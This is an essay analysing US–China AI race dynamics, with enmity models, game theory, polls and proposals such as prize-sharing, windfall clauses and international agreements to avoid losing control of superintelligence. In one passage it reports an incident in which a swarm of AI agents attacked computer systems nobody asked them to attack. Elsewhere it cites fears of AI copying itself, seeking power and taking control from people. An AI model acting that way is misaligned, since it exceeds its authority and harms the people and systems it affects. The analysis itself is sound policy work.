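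Rendall and colleagues write that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, so they recommend that states share their safety research. Their claim about states' interests is true only if enmity is below 1. A state with an enmity of 1.5 would still accept help with safety, since it would like its own AI to work, but it would not offer any. Its rivals might still want to help it, because they would suffer too if its AI escaped.

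Raising enmity above 1 doesn't make the race more reckless in this model. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the follower could catch up only by taking no precautions. A follower with an enmity of 5 would be even more desperate, but it would have no precautions left to give up, so the chance of disaster stays at 90%. Higher enmity does change how a state behaves after it has lost, or when it can see that it is about to lose.

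Such a state also becomes impossible to frighten into giving way. Suppose that catastrophe is certain if both sides race and impossible otherwise. Suppose also that if both hold back, they develop AI carefully and each has an even chance of winning.

| Enmity | Race while the rival holds back | Both hold back | Hold back while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
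| 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |

At 0.4, this is a game of Chicken. Each side would like to race while the other holds back, but if it is sure the other will race, it does better to give way and get 0.6 than to race and get 0. At 1.5, giving way is worse than catastrophe, so each side races whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would still be better off if both held back. Above 2, both holding back is no longer better than both racing, because an even chance of losing is worse than certain catastrophe.

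A verified moratorium could still work, because no state loses the race while all of them have stopped. With the payoffs used earlier for such a pause, a state should keep to it as long as it puts the chance of cheating below 1/(1 + 4e), where e is its enmity. That limit falls from 38% at an enmity of 0.4 to 14% at 1.5. A state that would rather see everyone dead than lose would therefore need much stronger evidence of compliance from inspectors, but they could in principle provide it.

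## How leaders, regimes and publics rank the two outcomes

The race models represent each state as one person with a single level of enmity. In practice, a few people decide whether to race, and they may lose far more from defeat than the citizens who share the risk.

### Who pays for a defeat

American-led forces invaded Iraq in 2003 and removed Saddam Hussein from power within weeks. He was hanged after three years in custody. The war and the violence that followed killed very many Iraqis, but most of the population outlived him. For a ruler in that position, defeat is almost as bad as human extinction, because either would kill him.

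Elected leaders usually risk less. Anthony Eden resigned as British prime minister in January 1957 after the failed invasion of Suez, and lived for another 20 years. The political scientist Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that leaders who expect prison, exile or death even after a small defeat tend to keep fighting wars they will probably lose, because a bigger defeat can hardly make things worse for them.

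Suppose a ruler expects prison after losing an AI race, and values that at 20 on the scale where winning is worth 100 and extinction 0. The citizens expect to keep their homes and most of their freedom, and value defeat at 80. The ruler's enmity is then 0.8 and the public's is 0.2. These are the highest risks of catastrophe each would accept to avoid losing:

| The race | Ruler (0.8) | Public (0.2) |
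|---|---|---|
| Victory is certain without a catastrophe, and the rival's AI is safe | 80% | 20% |
| The same, but the rival's AI has a 15% risk | 83% | 32% |
| Victory is an even chance, and the race makes both AIs equally risky | 67% | 11% |

In the simplest race, with a 30% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 70 points to both the ruler and the public. The ruler gains 50 points by racing instead of accepting defeat, while the public loses 10. They could therefore agree on every fact about the technology and still disagree about whether to race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the public would keep to a mutual pause with an equal rival, but the ruler would break it. Even a ruler who gave the citizens' fate the same weight as their own would have an enmity of 0.5, too high for the pause to last.

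Enmity also varies among the public. An average of 0.2 could mean that four-fifths of people are at 0.05 and the rest, perhaps dissidents or members of a minority that the rival persecutes, are at 0.8. Most voters would then refuse any risk above 5% in the simplest race. Members of one government can differ just as much. After Japan's defeat in 1945, Emperor Hirohito kept his throne, while the Allies hanged his wartime prime minister, Hideki Tojo.

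### What American officials have said

In September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, reporters asked Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He was open to guardrails, but said people were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' worries as overblown or self-serving.

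Trump's remarks are about how likely a disaster is, so they are very weak evidence of how he would rank defeat and loss of control if he thought both were possible. Someone who puts the chance of losing control near zero should race at almost any level of enmity toward the rival, even if he thinks losing control would be worse than defeat.

JD Vance came closer to comparing the two outcomes. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The word "enslaved" suggests strong enmity. But he was objecting to a pause by the United States alone, which is no reason to reject one that both sides could verify.

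On other occasions Vance has spoken only about losing the race. He told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Blaze Media's *Full pedal to the metal* covers an interview with the radio host Glenn Beck in which he compared falling behind in AI to fighting M-16 rifles with muskets.

Other officials talk about the lead in much the same way. In clips that Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played in June, Treasury Secretary Bessent says the United States wants to keep its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says it "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Neither mentions loss of control there, nor did a congressional commission in its 2024 recommendation, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned both dangers, AsiaOne reports. He wanted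 safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away" and wanted to keep the American edge over China, but he didn't say how much of one he would give up for the other. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, called for decisive action to slow development.

Some of these officials may not have superintelligence in mind. Beall (2025) told a House committee that the United States is in two AI races with China. One is a familiar contest for a commercial, military and geopolitical edge. The other is towards superintelligence, and he thought it got less attention because it is unprecedented and harder to grasp. An official who says that America can't lose may be thinking of the first race, where nobody is proposing to risk extinction, and might refuse even a 1% risk of it in the second.

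### What company heads have said

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written about both dangers for years, but his emphasis has changed. In January 2025, he and Matthew Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the incoming Trump administration could establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world" (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). They expected AI by 2027 to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and able to design new weapons. Their argument was about who would have the AI, and it assumed that somebody would be in charge of it.

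A year later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was entering a "rite of passage" that its institutions might not be mature enough to survive, though he warned against treating doom as inevitable. In May 2026, Anthropic returned to the danger of losing the race in a paper with two scenarios for 2028. Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that it would be no comfort if an "authoritarian triumph" relied on American computing power.

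In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and this acceleration could outpace people's ability to control them. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

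Amodei does weigh the two outcomes in this essay. He writes that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. His plan is meant to avoid a choice between these dangers. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states as far as they could verify compliance. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger without giving up the American lead. The plan leaves open which danger should take priority if he's wrong and a safe pace means letting China get ahead.

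Anthropic's decision to build AI doesn't settle how Amodei ranks the two outcomes either. He has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25%, but building despite that risk doesn't imply that his enmity is at least that high. If other developers would go ahead anyway and run the same risk, building could make sense even to someone with an enmity of zero.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those factors, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. A critic quoted in *AI and nationalism are a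 deadly combination* thinks Amodei neglects the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another. Both critics object to the claim that defeat is likely or would be total, and could still believe that life under a victorious China would be unpleasant.

Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei about slowing down. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had written of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", a goal that concerns only the race (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Staff may see things differently from their employers. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government in July to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. They said their companies were close to fully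 automating that research, which would be seriously dangerous.

Company heads also have their own commercial interests. A rival in California could ruin an American AI company without the United States losing to another country, and companies can cite a race with China to argue for lighter regulation. Limits on chip sales, which Amodei supports, would hold back Chinese competitors. These interests don't make the warnings insincere, but they are a reason not to treat the warnings as evidence of national enmity.

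### What Beijing fears

Amodei's September essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation in pacing AI while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. These replies are about China being held back, and don't compare that with an AI that nobody controls.

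Official Chinese documents treat loss of control as a serious risk. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in 2023, asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. A safety framework that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 lists the risk that AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. A second version in 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles. But in 2017 the government also set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Chinese leaders often repeat the maxim that those who fall behind get beaten. The usual official formula is that China will balance development and security, which leaves open what it would do if it couldn't have both.

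Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies the Chinese elite, thinks the Party is cautious about AI partly to protect its own power. In a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said its leaders are very afraid that someone outside the Party, or even inside it, will use AI to usurp their power, so they want a way to stop everything if they have to. He cited a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier he expects to oversee AI. Ding said China shouldn't go all out on AI before it knew where the brakes were. Shih is "all but certain" that somebody at the headquarters of the AI company DeepSeek can pull the plug, because every major Chinese internet company has such people. He expects the Party to put more of them in government agencies and in companies that use AI.

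A party that cares mostly about staying in power might be more cautious with AI than a government with nobler aims, because it would lose power if its AI escaped. But it would also lose power if the United States won completely and overthrew it. If power is all that matters to it, both outcomes are total losses, so its enmity is 1.

Whether a ruling party races then depends on the kind of defeat it expects. Suppose that racing brings a 20% chance of losing control and a 30% chance of defeat, while holding back brings 5% and 60%. A party that expected any defeat to end its rule would race, because racing lowers its total chance of losing power from 65% to 50%. A party that expected its nuclear weapons to keep it in office after a defeat would hold back, because that lowers its chance of losing power from 20% to 5%.

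The brakes Shih describes may not be much use against a superintelligence, either. When Patel asked what would make someone pull the plug, Shih's first example was an AI producing material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than censors could remove it. People can see forbidden articles appearing, but a dangerous AI might behave well until it was too late to switch it off. The brakes also depend on officials being willing to report bad news. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19.

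Shih thinks Beijing is ambitious as well as cautious. He says that Xi wants to win, that Beijing reacted to DeepSeek's success with enthusiasm, and that it will pour money into AI. It is less clear whether Beijing wants superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that some of those actors probably believe it and others may be exaggerating, as groups with privileged information and something to gain from a rivalry have done before. Kyle Chan of Brookings, a guest on The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, also thinks China is running a different race from the American pursuit of AGI.

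China's behavior provides some support for this. It has been turning down Nvidia H200 chips that Washington was willing to let it buy, apparently to help its own chipmakers. A government that thought the next two years would decide everything would be unlikely to do that. On the other hand, DeepSeek's founder has long said that AGI is the goal, and Alibaba's chief executive talked publicly about superintelligence in 2025. The race story could be true despite its American origin, but American statements are poor evidence of Chinese enmity.

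### What pollsters have asked the public

American policymakers are trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and sustain innovation. Sebastian Mallaby argues on *The Spillover*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, that these goals partly conflict. Polls show that voters also want to stay ahead of China and are anxious about AI.

In spring 2025 Gallup surveyed about 3,100 American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Of those surveyed, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules.

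That last question does force a choice, but between rules and speed rather than between losing the race and losing control. A country with a comfortable lead could slow development and still win, and "AI safety and data security" covers leaked medical records as well as loss of control of superintelligence.

A 2024 YouGov poll of about 1,000 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, came closer to comparing the two outcomes. Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone who feared only America's enemies could have chosen it.

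Other polls cover superintelligence more directly but leave out rival countries. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. In a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI in January 2025, 60% favoured banning AI smarter than humans. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI both campaign against building superintelligence. Respondents could have agreed with either proposal while assuming that China would have to stop too.

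Evidence about the Chinese public is even less direct. In Edelman's 2025 survey of trust, which covered about 1,150 people in each of 28 countries, 72% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, against 32% of Americans. People who trust AI presumably worry less about losing control of it, but we can't infer from this how Chinese respondents feel about an American victory. Some may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes.

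Asking people about each fear separately can't show how they would trade one outcome against the other, however many people answer. Two people might both tell a pollster that they are very concerned about a Chinese victory and very concerned about AI escaping control, even though one thinks extinction is ten times worse than defeat and the other thinks it is only slightly worse. If they had to choose between certain defeat and a race with a 30% risk of extinction, the first would accept defeat and the second would race.

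In a more useful poll, pollsters would tell respondents that a rival is certain to win unless their country hurries, and that hurrying would bring either victory or, with some stated probability, the death of everyone. They could give different groups a probability of 1%, 5%, 20% or 50%. The probability at which support for hurrying fell below half would roughly measure the typical respondent's enmity toward the rival. Pollsters should also ask about an agreement in which both countries stop, since many people would probably choose that. Even then, the answers would need the same caution as the Cold War polls about nuclear war.

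### Countries that cannot win

Most people live in countries with no realistic chance of building superintelligence first, so they would lose the race whichever of the two great powers won it.

How much such a country should care which side wins depends on how different it expects the two sides to be. The table uses invented numbers, in which extinction is worth 0 and a country's present independence, or its own victory, is worth 100.

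| | American victory | Chinese victory | Break-even risk for preventing a Chinese victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| A distant neutral country | 65 | 60 | 8% |
| Taiwan | 90 | 20 | 78% |

The neutral country would want the United States to run at most an 8% risk of catastrophe to beat China, while the United States would accept up to 40%. Both value a Chinese victory at 60, but the neutral country has much less to gain from an American one. If the two powers raced evenly with a 15% risk of catastrophe, the race would be worth about 53 to the neutral country, compared with 100 for a pause that kept the present situation going. Third countries differ, however. Taiwan could have a higher enmity towards a Chinese victory than the United States does, because Beijing claims it as part of China.

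Few people abroad seem eager for either the United States or China to win. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate the use of AI effectively and 27% trusted China, compared with 53% for the European Union. Gallup has found that more people around the world disapprove than approve of American leadership, and the same is true of China's. People who don't trust a country to regulate AI probably wouldn't be very willing to live under its superintelligence, though the two attitudes are different.

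China and the United States each present themselves as the safer patron. At the Paris summit, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, speaking for Xi, said that China wanted to help set global rules for AI, according to Fortune (2025). China argues that its open-source models benefit everyone, while critics see them as a way to spread its influence. Vance warned the same audience against depending on technology from authoritarian governments. But he had earlier floated rethinking American commitments to NATO if Europe cracked down on Elon Musk's platform X, which is unlikely to have reassured Europeans about relying on the United States.

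Some governments would rather compete. President Emmanuel Macron, the summit's host, announced new investment and said "We're in the race". If Europe only wants useful AI of its own, competing may make it less dependent on others. A serious European attempt at superintelligence would have a small chance of winning, and it would add another competitor to the race and probably make the race more dangerous.

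Other countries have more leverage as suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes a large share of those chips. Their governments could in principle make supplies conditional on safety rules for both powers. So far, the Netherlands has restricted sales to China, partly under American pressure, but has placed no similar restriction on the United States. Countries that rely on American protection, as the Netherlands does, may find it hard to obstruct American AI development even if they think the United States is taking too much risk.

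## Whether making defeat less costly would slow a race

Leaders, citizens and third countries fear defeat to different degrees, but all of them should accept less risk to avoid defeat if it were less bad. A winner could make it less bad by sharing some of its gains with those who come second (prize-sharing), or by guaranteeing their territory and self-rule. But the offer would have to be good enough to change the rival's decision, and the rival would have to believe it.

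### A race that catastrophe doesn't deter

The finance researcher David Tan makes one of the strongest arguments for prize-sharing in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. In his model, two states can each deploy an AGI. The first to do so, the leader, pays an investment cost, I. With probability π the AGI works and is worth V, and the other state, the follower, gets a share S of that. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. The leader's expected payoff is

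(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, because an escaped AI harms the follower as much as the leader. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's leaves

(1 − 2S)πV − I.

A state that expects its rival to deploy will try to deploy first whenever this quantity is above zero. That condition does not depend on the size of the catastrophe, which Tan calls the cancellation effect.

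Suppose the investment is 10, the chance of success is 0.8, each state loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, and the follower gets nothing if the leader succeeds. Leading is better than following if the prize is above 12.5 (10 divided by 0.8). But the one-in-five chance of catastrophe adds an expected loss of 200 to the leader's investment, so leading is better than nobody deploying only if the prize is above 262.5 (210 divided by 0.8). Tan calls the range between these two prizes the "suicide region". At a prize of 100, for example, the leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, so each state would rather lead than follow, even though both would prefer that nobody deployed.

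If the loss from a catastrophe were 2,000 instead, deploying would be worthwhile only for a prize above 512.5, but states would still start at a prize of 12.5. Even the chance of catastrophe matters only because it makes the prize less likely. With a prize of 100, a state would rather lead than follow at any risk of catastrophe below 90%.

This is a special case of the break-even rule for a state whose rival will go ahead anyway. If the rival's AI is exactly as dangerous as the state's own, staying out of the race doesn't reduce the danger. Ignoring the investment cost, any enmity above zero is then a reason to race. In the example, enmity is only about 0.09 when the prize is 100.

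Sharing the prize narrows the gap between winning and losing, which is the part of the calculation that doesn't cancel out. Each point of the prize that goes to the follower narrows the gap by two points, because the leader loses one and the follower gains one.

| Follower's share | States deploy at a prize above | Deploying pays the leader above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 262.5 |
| 25% | 25 | 350 |
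| 40% | 62.5 | 437.5 |
| 45% | 125 | 477 |
| 48.8% | 512.5 | 512.5 |

The last column rises because the leader keeps less of the prize. Tan's formula for the share that closes the gap between the two thresholds is (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D), which here is 200/410, or about 49%. At that share, both thresholds equal 512.5, which is also the prize at which deployment starts to benefit the two states taken together.

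Nearly all the improvement comes in the last few percentage points. Even if a winner gave away 40% of everything, which would be extraordinarily generous by historical standards, the suicide region would still run from 62.5 to 437.5. Armstrong and colleagues' model is similarly discouraging, since lowering enmity in a close race makes a large difference only once enmity is already low.

The formula also leaves out the loss of sovereignty that Tan says comes with defeat. A follower with no share of a successful AGI gets zero, the same as if nobody had built one. If defeat took away something worth 100, such as its independence, the follower would need about 57% of the prize to close the gap.

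### When waiting makes people safer

The cancellation assumes that waiting makes a state no safer, because its rival will immediately deploy an equally dangerous AI. Yet in the same model, safety improves with time. Tan sets the chance of success at 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research, λ is how fast that research progresses, and e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. If four years of research bring the chance of success to 80%, eight years bring it to 96%. With a prize of 100, deploying after four years would give the two states a combined loss of 330, while deploying after eight would give them a combined gain of 6. They don't wait because each compares leading with following at the same moment, and never compares deploying now with deploying later.

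Even one state's restraint can reduce the danger if it allows the other to slow down. In the example, leading is worth −130. If a state gave way and its rival's extra care raised the rival's chance of success from 80% to more than 87%, following would be worth more than leading. If a catastrophe were worth −10,000, the rival would need to reach only 80.7%. So the severity of a catastrophe matters again once waiting makes one less likely, and the worse it would be, the smaller the improvement in safety needed to justify waiting. A rival with no other serious competitor might well slow down in this way, but one with several others close behind it probably wouldn't.

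If a state expects its rival's AI to be more dangerous than its own, a larger catastrophe gives it more reason to race. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium", equal to D times the difference between the two AIs' chances of success. If a state gives its own AI an 80% chance and its rival's 75%, the premium is 50. That is more than the investment, so the state would rather deploy first even if the prize were worthless to it. A share of the winnings wouldn't reassure such a state, because it fears the rival's mistakes.

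Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful result because both states in their model can pause. A mutual pause removes the risk of catastrophe, so a state that breaks it creates a new danger, and the harm from that danger no longer cancels out. Abraham and colleagues also find that restraint can last if the added danger is large enough. Tan attributes the difference to timing. In their model countries choose before the race begins, while in his each assumes the other will accelerate.

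The amount of sharing required differs just as much. In Roussel and colleagues' model, equal states can keep up a mutual pause if enmity is below about 0.39, so cutting enmity from 0.5 to 0.35 could be enough to sustain one. In Tan's model, the same cut would achieve very little. Prize-sharing therefore looks much more useful for protecting an agreement to stop than for replacing one.

Tan gives a further reason to combine the two. Early in a race, inspectors can calm it by showing each side that the other is nowhere near deployment. Near the end, they may intensify it, because a state that learns its rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. The state is less likely to do this if second place is worth something.

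He also proposes requiring developers to post a large deposit before they deploy, which they would lose if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice each state's loss from a catastrophe to remove the suicide region. He acknowledges that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still discourage some early deployment.

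### Windfall clauses

A windfall clause is a developer's promise to give away a large part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread wealth. Bova and colleagues then added it to Armstrong and colleagues' model to see whether it would also make a race safer.

In their version, the winner gives a fraction τ of its prize to good causes. Firms may not value those causes as much as their own profits, so Bova and colleagues introduce "donation enmity", d, which runs from 0 (a donation is as good as keeping the money) to 1 (it is as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies the firms' enmity towards one another by

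(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

If two firms have an enmity of 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.1, then without a clause the leader's safety level is 0.2, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If both firms pledge half the prize and donation enmity is 0.2, their enmity falls to 0.28 and the leader's safety rises to 0.36. Although the leader has promised to give away half its winnings, its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.32 because a disaster is less likely. If both pledged 83%, the leader could be completely safe, and its payoff would rise to 0.83.

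The loser in this model gains because it also cares about the winner's causes, even though it receives no money. Two rival firms, for example, might both value a cure for malaria. Two governments would have to find causes they both valued, which is easier for medicine than for anything that affects the balance of power.

Bova and colleagues find that firms would often gain by signing a windfall clause. When firms don't yet know who is ahead, two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2 gain from pledging the entire prize if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. That limit is higher in more dangerous races, where firms have more to gain from safety. With enough competitors, firms should sign even if they would mind the donations more than a rival's victory. Once firms know who is ahead, a leader that would otherwise cut corners can gain from a suitable clause at any donation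 enmity up to 0.5, and sometimes higher. A leader far enough ahead to be safe already would only give money away by signing. An American government that was very confident of its lead might see a windfall clause in the same way.

The clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, so no firm risks being the only one to make the promise. Bova and colleagues call it credible because firms have little reason to withdraw as they learn more about their positions in the race. But this reasoning covers only the period before a firm wins. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it, and they leave how to apply the clause across borders to later work.

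Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* develops the idea into a global dividend system. It points out that the countries most exposed to AI disruption often lack the tax base to support people who lose their jobs. Such a system could matter a great deal to those countries, but they aren't deciding whether to race for superintelligence, so it would probably do little to slow the race.

### Why money is not enough

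Lost income is a small part of why the states that do decide fear defeat. In the invented example used earlier for the degrees of defeat, a government has an enmity of 0.265, of which only 0.025 comes from the chance of ending up with a smaller share of the economy. If the winner fully compensated for that loss, enmity would fall to 0.24. A believable guarantee of self-rule that cut the badness of total defeat from 0.9 to 0.5 would lower enmity to about 0.21.

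The difference is larger for a government that puts the chance of total defeat at 42%. Money would reduce its enmity from about 0.47 to 0.45, while the guarantee would reduce it to 0.30. Only the guarantee would take it below the limit for a stable mutual pause.

A guarantee of self-rule could protect the loser's borders and its elections or existing institutions, and keep out foreign troops. It would be worth much more if the loser also kept a working nuclear deterrent, since it could then defend the other terms itself. On Pettit's view of freedom, a country that governs itself only while the winner permits it is still dominated, however generous the terms.

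How good a guarantee is also depends on who is deciding. A promise to leave the Chinese Communist Party in power would probably lower its leaders' enmity more than any dividend paid to Chinese citizens. But it would be bad for citizens who want the Party gone, and many Americans would hate to offer it.

### What recent proposals offer the side that comes second

*How to make the future better* suggests that the United States might find ways to commit credibly to sharing the benefits of AI. It lists this among ways to stop autocracies becoming dominant, alongside export controls and better protection against theft, so a reader in Beijing might reasonably doubt how much of the benefit is meant for China.

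William MacAskill makes a more detailed proposal in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, which Forethought published in January 2026 as a work in progress. An expert panel, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when AI had begun to accelerate progress dramatically. The United States would promise in advance that it would then pause frontier development for a month and hold a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused verifiably and didn't steal American models. The delegates would draft treaties on matters such as new weapons, resources in space, and protecting democracy once robots can do the work of soldiers and police.

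A state in second place would be heard and would perhaps get a treaty right to some of the new resources. MacAskill expects that the United States would still be "calling the shots", so the second-place state wouldn't get a veto. He compares this with the founding of the United Nations, whose charter was largely written by Americans. He considers giving other countries more power, but thinks this would be much harder politically. The leader also can pause for a month with little loss only if it is well over a month ahead.

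The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deal that would offer China considerably more. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would find nearly all the world's AI chips, move them to data centres that both could inspect, and raise the permitted level of AI at the same rate. Alexander thinks China would welcome "an enforced tie" because it is behind. Neither country would lose the race, so China wouldn't have to rely on the generosity of an American victor.

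Keeping the tie would take continual effort. If two economies started out equal and grew at 150% and 100% a year, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after a decade. The plan therefore restricts the fastest growth to special zones that all the parties monitor.

Other countries would agree to follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth, but they would have little say. Americans would receive a citizen's dividend of $25,000 a year in 2033, rising to the equivalent of $1.6 million in 2035. *Job-less utopia* says people elsewhere would receive less, because the plan's authors thought equal payments implausible. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that people who were wealthy before AGI could end up with permanent property rights over much of space, while everyone else became an underclass, though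 a rich one by today's standards. People could then be far better off than now but unable to improve their relative position.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that China would probably not want the tie. China already leads in batteries, solar panels, industrial robots and electricity generation, and its leaders may not believe that a few months' delay in AI will ruin them. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true if both governments judge their positions correctly, but if each expects to win, each will see a tie as a sacrifice.

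Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the same two countries, that would halt dangerous advances but still let people use today's safe applications. The runner-up would keep roughly its present position while the agreement held. The leader would give up the chance to turn its lead into a larger advantage, so it would want very good evidence that the other side had stopped.

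Joint projects would share control of the AI itself. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours one overseen by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. Members would have some influence over the winning AI, which is worth more than a promise of money from its owner. But China would get nothing from this and would face several countries' combined resources. Its companion essay, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, lists a larger lead over competitors as a possible benefit. A larger lead makes total defeat more likely for a state outside the coalition, so the project could increase China's enmity even if it reduced enmity among allies.

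Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests learning from Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that the United States helped to create in the 1960s. The paper leaves voting shares and benefit-sharing to future work, though a second-placed state would care about these most. In Intelsat, the United States began with a majority of the votes, and its share fell as other countries joined and used the system more. The Soviet Union stayed out at first and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, which suggests that a great power may prefer an inferior system of its own to junior membership in its rival's.

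Countries with no chance of winning could reduce the harm of losing without relying on the winner's generosity. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that such countries pool data centres and research and specialise in reliable AI, partly to preserve their sovereignty. This would give them something to bargain with, although it might not protect them from a superintelligence much more capable than anything they had.

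### Whether a winner would keep its word

A state with a decisive strategic advantage could break any promise it had made about what happens after the race, and nobody could punish it.

In Tan's model, a promise that might be broken has the same effect as a smaller promise that is certain to be kept. Closing the gap in the example takes an expected share of about 49%, so if states promised an even split of the prize, they would have to be about 98% sure that the winner would honor the promise. If they were only 80% sure, the promised share would have to be about 61%, and a winner that owed that much would have more reason to default.

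Such guarantees to weaker states have a mixed record. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. China promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy for 50 years from 1997, then imposed a national security law in 2020 under which the authorities have jailed many of the city's opposition politicians. By contrast, the Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Austria in 1955, in a settlement that made Austria neutral, and never sent them back. But sending them back would have risked a confrontation with the United States, and the winner of an AI race might face no such risk.

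The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat and expects American law to make the United States comply. If this is right, American promises are more reliable than Chinese ones. But a president can legally withdraw from many agreements, as Donald Trump did from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. And courts that can restrain a president today might be unable to restrain one who controlled a superintelligence.

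MacAskill considers the objection that the United States would soon be too powerful to be bound by his treaties. He replies that it might choose to honour them, and that the parties could include enforcement, for example by agreeing to leave all further AI development to an international collaboration. He also wants the convention to meet while other countries can still threaten to steal models, withhold equipment or use nuclear weapons. The timing seems to me the strongest part of the proposal, because a state can demand lasting safeguards only while it can make such threats.

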